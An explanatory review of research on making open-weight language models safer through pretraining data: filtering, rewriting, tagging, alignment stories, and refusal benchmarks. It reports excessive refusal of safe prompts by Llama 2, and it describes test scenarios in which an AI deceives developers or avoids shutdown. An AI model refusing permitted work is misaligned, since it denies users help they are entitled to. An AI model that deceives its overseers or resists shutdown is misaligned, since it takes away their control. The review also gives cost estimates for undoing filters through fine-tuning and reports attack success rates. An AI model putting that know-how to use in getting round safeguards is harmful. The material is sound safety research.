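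Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for document filtering. They compared it with a different post-training method, which trains a model to produce random internal activity when it encounters the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing this method, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many. The experiments used different subjects, safeguards and measures of success, any of which could explain the gap in results. Still, document filters do not always have an order-of-magnitude advantage over post-training safeguards.

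### What recovery costs as models grow

Maiwald and colleagues directly measured the cost of undoing a filter. They trained their filtered protein models on the missing viral proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size. Computing is given in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The researchers give dollar figures for the largest model, based on a price of $4 per hour for an H100 chip. The figures for the other two models use the same conversion.

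| Model size | Restoring prediction of viral proteins | Approximate cost | Restoring prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs |

Undoing the filtering takes more training in a larger model because filtering takes more away from it. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1, while the filtered models' predictions improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, both improved by about 0.23. The larger models learned more from each step of further training, but they had more to recover.

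Rathi and Radford likewise found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with size. The two studies appear to disagree about recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining budget to relearn the missing subject, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. Part of this difference may arise because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger language models on more text. The larger language models could therefore have needed more tokens to relearn the subject, even though those tokens made up a smaller share of the budget.

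Either way, recovery costs very little. Every protein model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of its pretraining. If the same share applied to gpt-oss-120b's 2.1 million chip-hours, recovery would cost at most about $37,000 at the same hourly price. This is a crude extrapolation from protein models to a much larger text model, but it suggests that rising computing costs would deter individuals well before they deterred an organisation.

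Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They interpret its 10,000 steps as the amount of training that restores the lost knowledge, but *Deep Ignorance* describes this as the amount its models withstood. Maiwald and colleagues priced one training run of that length at about $50 and did not show that it fully restores the knowledge.

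*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more for little extra money. It says suitable data would probably be harder to get than compute. The WMDP tests and datasets, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, and someone collecting dangerous material would also need the expertise to recognise it. Data for protein models is much easier to get because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

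The effort needed to assemble a good enough set of documents is harder to judge for biology text. The papers used to retrain the filtered models came from PubMed, a database of published biomedical research, so the difficulty was in choosing them rather than getting access. None of these studies measured how well a less careful selection would work. The protection that filtering gives against a determined user therefore depends on an amount of effort that remains unmeasured.

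### Information supplied in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could still use information about biological threats when it was supplied in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions on the subject, each based on the abstract of a published paper. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract, as the unfiltered one did.

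This limit matters for ordinary chat products, many of which search the web or let users upload documents. Circuit Breaking helped because it disrupted the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from, so models with this safeguard often failed to give the answer even when it was in the passage. But no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

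One reasonable reply is that a person with a search tool can read the papers without a model's help, so a model that merely repeats them adds little. Passing the test shows only that a model can find a fact in a paragraph, since the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand. It doesn't show that a model without background knowledge could combine findings from fifty papers or work out why an experiment had failed, which are the kinds of help that would concern a biosecurity expert most.

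The amount of background knowledge a model needs for such work probably changes as models improve. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a missing subject from a few examples in its prompt. They add that it would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar material, which would give a monitoring classifier more text to inspect. This is useful on a hosted service, but a downloaded copy without a guard has no classifier to inspect the reasoning.

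Companies that keep their weights private could use the limit to their advantage by offering a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for approved researchers. A developer of open weights can't restrict access this way, because every user gets the same file and can connect it to anything.

### Image generators trained without unsafe images

Results from image generation look much less favourable to filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same text-to-image model on collections of up to about 8 million pictures, varying the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. They gave each copy 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones covering nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm.

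With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. The rate was 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, as in the original data, and 26.4% when 9.6% were. Removing every image labelled unsafe from the original collection therefore prevented only about a fifth of the unsafe outputs. These rates come from a hostile test, and on harmless prompts every model's rate was about 1%.

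Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid could combine them into a violent scene. To test whether the classifier had missed some unsafe pictures, they kept only training images that four separate classifiers all labelled safe, and the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. When they trained on real photographs and other web images instead of synthetic ones, it rose to 23.1%.

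Like most image generators, the model also drew on information from outside its training images, through a separate text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers and had already been trained on text. When the training set contained no unsafe images, replacing this encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Removing unsafe images therefore did not necessarily remove all unsafe training data from the system. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* had no such previously trained component because the researchers trained them from scratch.

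Part of the result should also apply to text, since a language model can write an insult that appears nowhere in its training data, just as an image generator can compose a new violent scene. The results by category in *No Safe Dose* are consistent with this. Output of nudity and sexual content closely tracked its share of the training data, but output of hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to theirs. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that nudity and sexual content require specific visual knowledge, while hate and self-harm depend more on context.

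Specialised scientific knowledge is closer to the visual case, and probably an extreme version of it. A model cannot easily assemble an unfamiliar laboratory result from general vocabulary, because someone had to discover that result. The 16.6% rate is therefore poor evidence that a biology filter would fail, and better evidence against relying on a filter to prevent harassment.

*No Safe Dose* also reports what happened when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small collection of attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The unsafe rate of the model that had never trained on a labelled unsafe image rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The rates of models with unsafe images in their pretraining data rose by fewer points but still ended up higher. The researchers think the extra training made the models better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including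 unsafe ones.

In the closest comparison for text, harmless training on Wikipedia left the filtered models' biothreat knowledge unchanged, the opposite of the image result. However, the image experiment counted unsafe outputs in response to hostile requests, while the text experiment counted correct answers to specialised questions. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals, so the image result is a plausible warning about behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect that missing facts will return.

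### From research models to large chat models

All of these experiments use substitutes for the weapons knowledge that developers worry about, such as medicine in one study and viral proteins in another. WMDP-Bio is closer to the real subject, but the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* came from papers in the same collection that supplied many of the test's questions, so the filter matched the test unusually well. The effect should be smaller for a developer who filters for threats that no existing test covers, and perhaps closer to Anthropic's result.

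The same overlap helped the attack, because the researchers retrained their models on material that matched the test. This makes the resistance they found more impressive. But multiple-choice questions test recall, and a harmful project would also require planning, troubleshooting and physical skill. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model that loses half its above-chance score on such questions would be much less useful to an attacker or only slightly less.

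Another difficulty is the small size of the model tested in *Deep Ignorance*. Without filtering, it scored 43.20% on the guess-resistant questions in one run of the test, compared with 64.63% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model of similar size with far more training. So the filter had relatively little knowledge to remove. A large model such as Beam, which outscored biologists on a test about pathogens, starts with much more knowledge.

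Encouragingly, filtering had a larger effect on larger models in the experiments on medicine and viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues cite another experiment that found the same in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But when Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their image generator, filtering lowered the unsafe rate by 3.4 points, compared with about 4 points at the original size. All of these models are small by current standards, and the trend in text could reverse. A larger corpus contains more documents that slip past the filter, and a more capable model may need fewer of them to learn the subject. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in random errors in their classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. They also found that a more aggressive filter could make up for a poor classifier in larger models, though it somewhat weakened what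 the model learned about everything else.

Filtering also disadvantages people with legitimate uses for the removed knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* used high-school and college questions to test whether its models kept the biology worth keeping. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the knowledge that the filter targeted. Its finding that filtering didn't damage unrelated abilities is sound, but it doesn't extend to a virologist or a hospital that wants help with infectious disease. A company with private weights can keep an unfiltered version for such users, but if an open-weight developer publishes both versions, the filter gives no protection because anyone can download the unfiltered one.

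Fraud and harassment need no rare knowledge, so filtering out dangerous knowledge would do little to prevent them. *Deep Ignorance* also tested whether filtering can reduce a model's general willingness to comply with harmful requests. It used a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one of which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to make compliant through fine-tuning, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with one type of adversarial prompt. The test covered only one pair of small models, but the result is consistent with the idea that a model can comply with a harmful request without having read an example of it.

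## Controlled experiments on teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

A developer can label difficult text in the corpus, rewrite it or add examples of a good response to it, instead of removing it. The model then learns how to treat such material as it learns to predict text. For fraud and harassment, this is more promising than filtering.

### Marking text as good or bad

The idea is slightly older than Llama 2. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and compared five ways of using human preferences during pretraining. The best overall was conditional training. An automatic scorer rated each sentence in the corpus, and software placed a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. If $c_i$ is the marker for sentence $x_i$,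 training maximises

$$\log p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \dots, c_n, x_n)$$

so the model learns from the bad sentences as well as the good ones, and also learns which marker goes with which. At the time of use, software starts the output with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training.

The average toxicity score of the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering also worked well, ranking first or second on each of the three tasks (avoiding toxic text, personal information and badly formatted code). But on the last two it reduced general ability more than any other method did, while conditional training reduced it only a little.

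To compare this with later tuning, Korbak and colleagues took standard models partway through pretraining and added the markers for only the second half or the last tenth of pretraining. Using markers from the start always worked better. On personal information, for example, the final score was 0.0013 with markers throughout and 0.0018 with markers in the second half (lower is better). The early markers also helped against automated adversarial prompting, but every model's score kept worsening over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

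The same scorers that labelled the corpus also graded the output, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can learn a particular scorer's standard for toxicity. The experiment also did not compare markers with a well-tuned version of reinforcement learning, the method Meta used for Llama 2. The researchers tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it did not perform as well as their supervised fine-tuning.

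### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied a longer list of measures to a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM and tested it as a chat model. They started by scoring web documents from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and two classifiers scored the rest. The team used the higher of the two classifier scores for each document, so that doubtful text counted as unsafe.

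The treatment of a document depended on its score:

- Documents that scored 0 stayed as they were.
- For scores of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text to keep its information and explain why the subject was sensitive. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
- For scores of 4 and 5, a language model turned the text into a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and gives a reason. The requests covered fraud, malware and harassment, among other subjects. Llama 3.1 8B also turned these dialogues into short educational articles, which the paper calls moral education.

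The researchers also inserted a special harmfulness tag into unsafe text, at about 5% of positions chosen at random, so that the model learned to expect the tag near harmful material. As the model writes, a decoding method called SafeBeam (unrelated to Reflection AI's Beam) keeps several possible continuations, calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each, and drops the riskier half.

All the models then went through nearly identical chat fine-tuning, which included safety examples. Immediately afterwards, they all handled harmful requests similarly well. Differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests from public test sets.

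| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tags added | About 8% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think that a model with no exposure to unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. By their figures, the refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, although they describe moral education as the step that helped most. Because the steps are cumulative, either might have had a larger or smaller effect in a different order.

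The tags had to be in the pretraining data to have their full effect. When the researchers introduced them only during chat fine-tuning, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%. The tags are also much less effective without SafeBeam, software that runs alongside the model and is not part of its weights. People ordinarily run downloaded copies without it, so 20.0% is probably a better guide for those copies than 8%.

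The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in false refusals, but its results section reports no increase on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

In a follow-up with the same kinds of data, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the safety material was introduced. Each model trained only on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of its 600 billion tokens, so the 100% model never saw the safety material. With ordinary decoding, that model was the least safe of the base models, and those that started on the safety material at 20% or 60% were the safest. With SafeBeam, introducing the material from the beginning worked best.

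The 100% model is in effect a filtered model, and it also seems to have lost factual knowledge. It answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on the safety material from the start. Models that received the material earlier also complied more often with harmless requests. At least at this size, removing everything a classifier flags can make a model less knowledgeable and less safe.

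### Training a model to check its own text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that even a safe corpus can teach unsafe behaviour, because a model can combine safe facts. They tested this using invented drug effects. They classed a statement like "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, since patients ask about side effects, but classed telling someone which drug causes heart failure as harmful, although it is the same fact in reverse.

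The researchers trained models of 135 million parameters on this material. When they removed only the harmful sentences, the model still gave harmful answers to 30.6% of adversarial prompts, and to 43.2% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, because it had inferred the reversed facts. When they instead rewrote the harmful sentences with a warning, the rates were higher, at 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

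Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short verdict after every segment of up to about 100 words. Qwen3Guard, a small guard classifier, labels each segment in advance as "safe", or as "unsafe" with a category. A marker that ends the text follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The chat fine-tuning data similarly begin each answer with a verdict on the user's request. The finished model has something like a guard classifier inside its own weights. In the artificial world, this method lowered the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%.

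Li, Tang and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with these verdicts on 100 billion tokens of real web text. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared it with a model that had seen verdicts only during fine-tuning. That model recognised 80.4% of unsafe answers, and the one with verdicts in both stages recognised 91.2%. False alarms rose slightly, as the share of "unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%.

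The model's safe behaviour also appeared to survive further training very well. Its rate of harmful compliance was 0% after mathematics training and 7% after training on harmful examples, while SafeLM and a standard model both exceeded 75% after the harmful examples. But the test assumed that the developer controlled the fine-tuning and could mix a few of the original training examples into the user's data. The developer also controlled the software running the model and made every answer begin with a verdict.

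Someone who downloads the weights need not take either precaution. Without them, harmful compliance rose to 20.75% after mathematics training and 79.5% after training on harmful examples. These are the relevant figures for an open-weight model, and the second is about as bad as with no special pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails in this setting.

### Whether toxic data helps later tuning

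Meta claimed in 2023 that a model pretrained on less aggressively filtered data needs fewer examples to become reasonably safe. The most direct test so far is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language. These posts made up 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

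Their reasoning starts from how models represent concepts. A model often represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, the paper measures its overlap with the others as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A high value means that pushing the model away from concept $i$ also disturbs some other concept. In a toy model, the value was high for a concept that was rare in the training data and fell as examples of that concept became more common. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore expected a model trained on more toxic text to have a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity did identify toxic text more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data.

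The next table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one whose training data was 10% toxic, the proportion that gave the best results with steering. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The scores measure the toxicity of responses to ToxiGen prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

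| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The toxic text made the base model worse but improved every treated model. The benefit was large for steering and DPO but under two points for supervised fine-tuning, the first step of Llama 2's safety tuning. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. In a test with 200 adversarial prompts, the toxic data made no useful difference without steering (82% of attempts succeeded, against 80% for the clean model). With strong steering, it lowered the success rate from 46% to 38.5%.

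Steering is also a problem for open-weight models because it has to run each time the model generates text, and a user who downloads the model can leave it off. That user would have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on clean data. The DPO result is more useful here because DPO changes the weights.

The experiment also used a much larger share of toxic text than Meta chose to leave in Llama 2's training data. Meta's audit flagged about 0.2% of Llama 2's documents as hateful, while the smallest addition of 4chan text was 5% of the corpus. The experiment shows that a large, deliberate addition of toxic text can help some kinds of later tuning, but not that the small amount in ordinary web text does the same.

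The five-point difference in *Safety Pretraining* between original and safe-only text is closer to Meta's situation, since both models learned from web documents and had the same safety examples. It points in Meta's favour, but it measures how well safety training held up after further training on mathematics, rather than how much safety training the model needed. None of these experiments varied the number of safety examples, so Meta's claim that fewer are enough remains untested. The claim also does not hold for every filter, since Rathi and Radford's token filtering made refusals easier to teach.

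### Toxic style and dangerous knowledge

These results are compatible with evidence that filtering removes dangerous knowledge, because toxic language and technical know-how depend on the corpus in different ways. Abuse uses common words and a familiar tone. The model trained only on clean text still scored 41.40 for toxicity, so cleaning the corpus had not removed the ability to produce abuse. It had removed practice in distinguishing abuse from ordinary speech, which later tuning can draw on.

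Helping with hazardous biology requires specific facts. Once a filter has removed enough of them from the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, it matters less whether the model recognises a request as dangerous. A developer could therefore filter out a narrow area of science but keep abusive text and add labels or explanations to it.

Rewriting shows why willingness and knowledge need separate treatment. It is meant to preserve information, which makes sense for the history of lynching but would be a serious defect for a laboratory protocol, because readers could still follow the protocol with a warning attached. The experiments are consistent with this. In *Safety Pretraining*, which mostly tested willingness, adding rewritten text gave a safer model than keeping only safe text. In the artificial drug world of *Beyond Safe Data*, where the facts themselves were harmful, rewriting did worse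 than filtering.

In the drug world, a narrow filter that removed only the harmful sentences left the model able to infer them, and the filter that worked also removed harmless knowledge about side effects. Hacking is a harder case than abuse or biology because it combines ordinary programming skill with specialised facts about particular vulnerabilities. None of these experiments tested whether filtering or teaching works better for hacking.

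Part of the remaining disagreement comes from testing models at different stages. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering made a base model much less toxic, and the clean base model in the 4chan experiment was also less toxic than the others. The advantage of toxic data appeared only after further treatment. A developer that publishes a base model for direct use, as Meta did alongside the chat versions of Llama 2, therefore has more reason to filter out abuse than one that publishes only a carefully tuned chat model.

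### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Another way to teach behaviour is to add stories and articles about how AI systems act to the training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that a model trained on many accounts of treacherous machines might behave treacherously when told it is an AI assistant. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline.

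The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that the AI pursued its own ends against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents per question about AI systems in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models.

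| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect poor understanding of the questions more than a tendency to misbehave. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain that way, and the rate also fell on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. In many of the added documents, the AI considers the harmful action and then rejects it, whereas the filtered model was trained on very little text about such choices.

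The gap remained, at 34% versus 9%, after identical chat fine-tuning and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The documents worked nearly as well when they appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training. Average scores on general ability fell by two to four points.

One result offers some support for Meta's argument. The model with added text about misbehaving AI was the worst of the four before fine-tuning, but afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily target bad behaviour that is common in a model's pretraining data, much as in the 4chan experiment.

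These questions are about an AI's own conduct, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They do not measure whether a model will write a scam email for a user, the kind of misuse that the safety examples in the fine-tuning mostly covered. The experiment is good evidence that added text can shape a small model's behaviour, but only indirect evidence about how models respond to harmful requests.

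### From small models to large ones

The main language models in these studies range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so the largest is about a tenth the size of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 4chan experiment used at most 25.7 billion tokens, little more than 1% of Llama 2's 2 trillion. Small models are also awkward to test for safety. Li, Tang and colleagues' models sometimes neither refused nor gave a harmful answer, but produced unrelated or incoherent text, so the researchers counted missing refusals and harmful answers separately.

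Larger models may depend less on safety verdicts in pretraining. The same researchers tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Among those trained on verdicts only during fine-tuning, larger models were better at recognising unsafe text quickly. Including verdicts in pretraining still gave an advantage at every size tested, but nobody knows whether it would at 70 billion parameters. Modern chat models also go through much longer fine-tuning than any of these, often including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

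In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested one of the methods on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, with discouraging results. The researchers trained the model on roughly 340 million tokens of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. One copy received the stories about well-behaved AI, another the stories about misbehaving AI, and a third neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

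On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. The models trained on good and bad stories had similar results on five of seven broader tests of chat behaviour, and on one of the other two the model trained on bad stories behaved better. Both did at least as well as the model trained without stories. The models' average scores on tasks they carried out as agents did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent in a model, so that later training corrects misbehaviour more easily.

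The stories were added only after standard pretraining, and 340 million tokens may be too few for a model of that size, so including them from the start could still work better. But the two-choice questions, on which the small models had improved so much, poorly predicted how the larger model behaved in conversations and tasks. The other methods, including rewriting, harmfulness tags and safety verdicts, may have the same weakness, and they were tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

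## Behaviour tests of released models running without a guard

Behaviour tests measure how well a downloaded chat model declines harmful requests without a guard classifier. Testers need only the finished model, so they can examine models far larger than those in the pretraining experiments. The result combines the effects of the data, the fine-tuning and any system prompt, which the test usually can't separate.

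### Llama 2 in early outside tests

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models and defences against 18 methods of obtaining harmful answers, most of them automated. Its 510 test items covered subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and misinformation. For most items, a classifier counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if it got the task wrong, so the test measures a model's willingness more than its knowledge.

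Llama 2's chat models were among the most robust. The three sizes gave harmful answers to between 0.8% and 2.8% of undisguised requests. Mistral 7B, whose developer had taken no specific safety measures, gave them to nearly half. Over all 16 methods for text, the published rates average 8% to 10% for the Llama 2 models, lower than for any other open model, and 62% for the worst, Zephyr 7B. But the most effective method succeeded against Llama 2 in 30% to 37.5% of cases.

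Size made no consistent difference within each family of models, but fine-tuning clearly did. Vicuna 7B and Orca 2 13B, which other teams fine-tuned from Llama 2's weights, gave harmful answers to about 24% and 44% of direct requests. Since all these models share Llama 2's pretraining, the later training must explain the gap. Llama 2's pretraining corpus was not filtered for harmful content, so the result also shows that a chat model can rarely give harmful answers even without such a filter.

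A low success rate for one attack doesn't guarantee a low rate for others. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist one family of attacks, whose success rates fell to between 0% and 5.5%. Three unrelated methods still succeeded 48% to 61% of the time.

HarmBench contains no harmless prompts, so it can't detect false refusals. Its designers also removed requests that many people might make for good reasons, which are the requests where caution does the most harm. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for false refusals. It has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person. The researchers read every answer themselves and counted answers that first declined and then helped anyway as partial refusals.

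| Model | Safe prompts refused in full | Safe prompts refused in part | Unsafe prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 answered none of the unsafe prompts but fully or partly refused almost 60% of the safe ones. It treated a question about where to buy a can of Coke as a request for illegal drugs. It fully refused 24 of 25 questions that used violent words in a safe setting, such as a video game, and partly refused the other. Mistral 7B, which did badly in HarmBench, refused almost none of the safe prompts. Adding a safety system prompt made Mistral 7B answer far fewer unsafe questions but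 refuse more safe ones.

HarmBench and XSTest therefore measure two sides of the same trade-off. Llama 2 stood out in HarmBench partly because Meta had trained it to be very cautious, and that caution also made it refuse safe prompts in XSTest. But the trade-off isn't fixed. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt halved its false refusals, while the number of unsafe prompts it only partly refused rose from one to five. The system prompt had therefore added almost no safety on XSTest's plainly worded questions, though it might have helped more against disguised ones. Meta dropped it after criticism that included an early version of the XSTest study.

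GPT-4, a closed model, rarely refused safe requests or complied with unsafe ones, so a model can be both safer than Mistral and more helpful than Llama 2. Röttger and colleagues think models refuse safe requests because they react to individual words instead of the whole question. They guess that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety examples, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data. A more capable model should be better at reading such words in context.

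XSTest is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Its prompts are single English sentences, and a model that handles all of them may still refuse a nurse's longer question about an overdose. The XSTest paper also reports that tiny changes in wording could turn an answer into a refusal.

### Thirteen open-weight models in 2026

Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on its own Iris Safety Evaluations, which cover 15 categories of harm. Three concern weapons (biological, chemical, and radiological or nuclear). The others are cyber offence, fraud, hate speech, self-harm, violence, privacy, copyright, adult sexual content, sexual crimes, non-sexual harm to children, coercive control and other illegal activities.

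Each category has 100 conversations written by people. Sixty are single requests, and 40 have several turns, three on average, at least one of which is harmful. In about half of all conversations, the user tries to get around the model's safety training. People also assigned each turn to one of four levels. The table shows how often Beam gave the desired response.

| Level of request | Desired response | Beam's rate |
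|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Grey area, but permissible | Answer, perhaps with limited detail | 70.8% |
| Grey area, but harmful | Decline or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Decline or redirect | 94.7% |

The scam email belongs to the last level, or to one of the two grey areas if the user claims to need it for staff training. Most of Beam's errors are in these grey areas, where it failed to answer nearly three in ten permissible requests and failed to decline or redirect about one in six harmful ones. Across all categories, it declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

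Reflection AI scored the answers conservatively. It counted any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the model gave only general information or left out the dangerous details. It also counted a failure when the model replaced the answer to a harmless request with safety advice. The scores therefore overstate both kinds of error to some extent. An answer to a harmful request is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the user received anything useful.

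Another language model, acting as a judge, classified the answers. To check it, Reflection AI had three people label each of 600 answers. On the distinction that matters for scoring, they agreed at 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with the human majority was also 0.8, and it matched 91.5% of the majority's labels. This is good enough to identify large differences between models, but gaps of three or four points mean little because the judge sometimes disagreed with people and each category contains at most about 150 harmful turns.

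The first three columns of figures in the next table show how often each model declined or redirected harmful requests in conversation, so higher is safer. The overall figure is an average of the published category rates. The last column shows harmful compliance in long simulated tasks with tools, where lower is safer.

| Model | Biological weapons | Fraud | All 15 categories | Harmful compliance with tools |
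|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 83.3% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 14.5% |
| Muse Glimmer | 87.4% | 90.5% | 85.7% | 18.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 47.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 67.1% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 44.1% |
| Inkling 1T | 63.5% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 61.1% | 83.0% | 76.2% (14 categories) | 12.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.0% | 81.1% | 74.7% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.7% | 75.8% | 72.8% | 9.8% |
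| Kimi K2.6 | 52.4% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.0% | 70.8% | 65.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.5% | 63.6% | 55.8% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.4% | 51.1% | 46.5% | 52.7% |

The rates vary most for biological weapons, from 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.4% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. Many developers of open models have therefore either not trained them to decline such requests reliably or chosen different limits on what they should decline. The rates can also change quickly, as when the biological weapons rate rose by more than 35 points between DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash.

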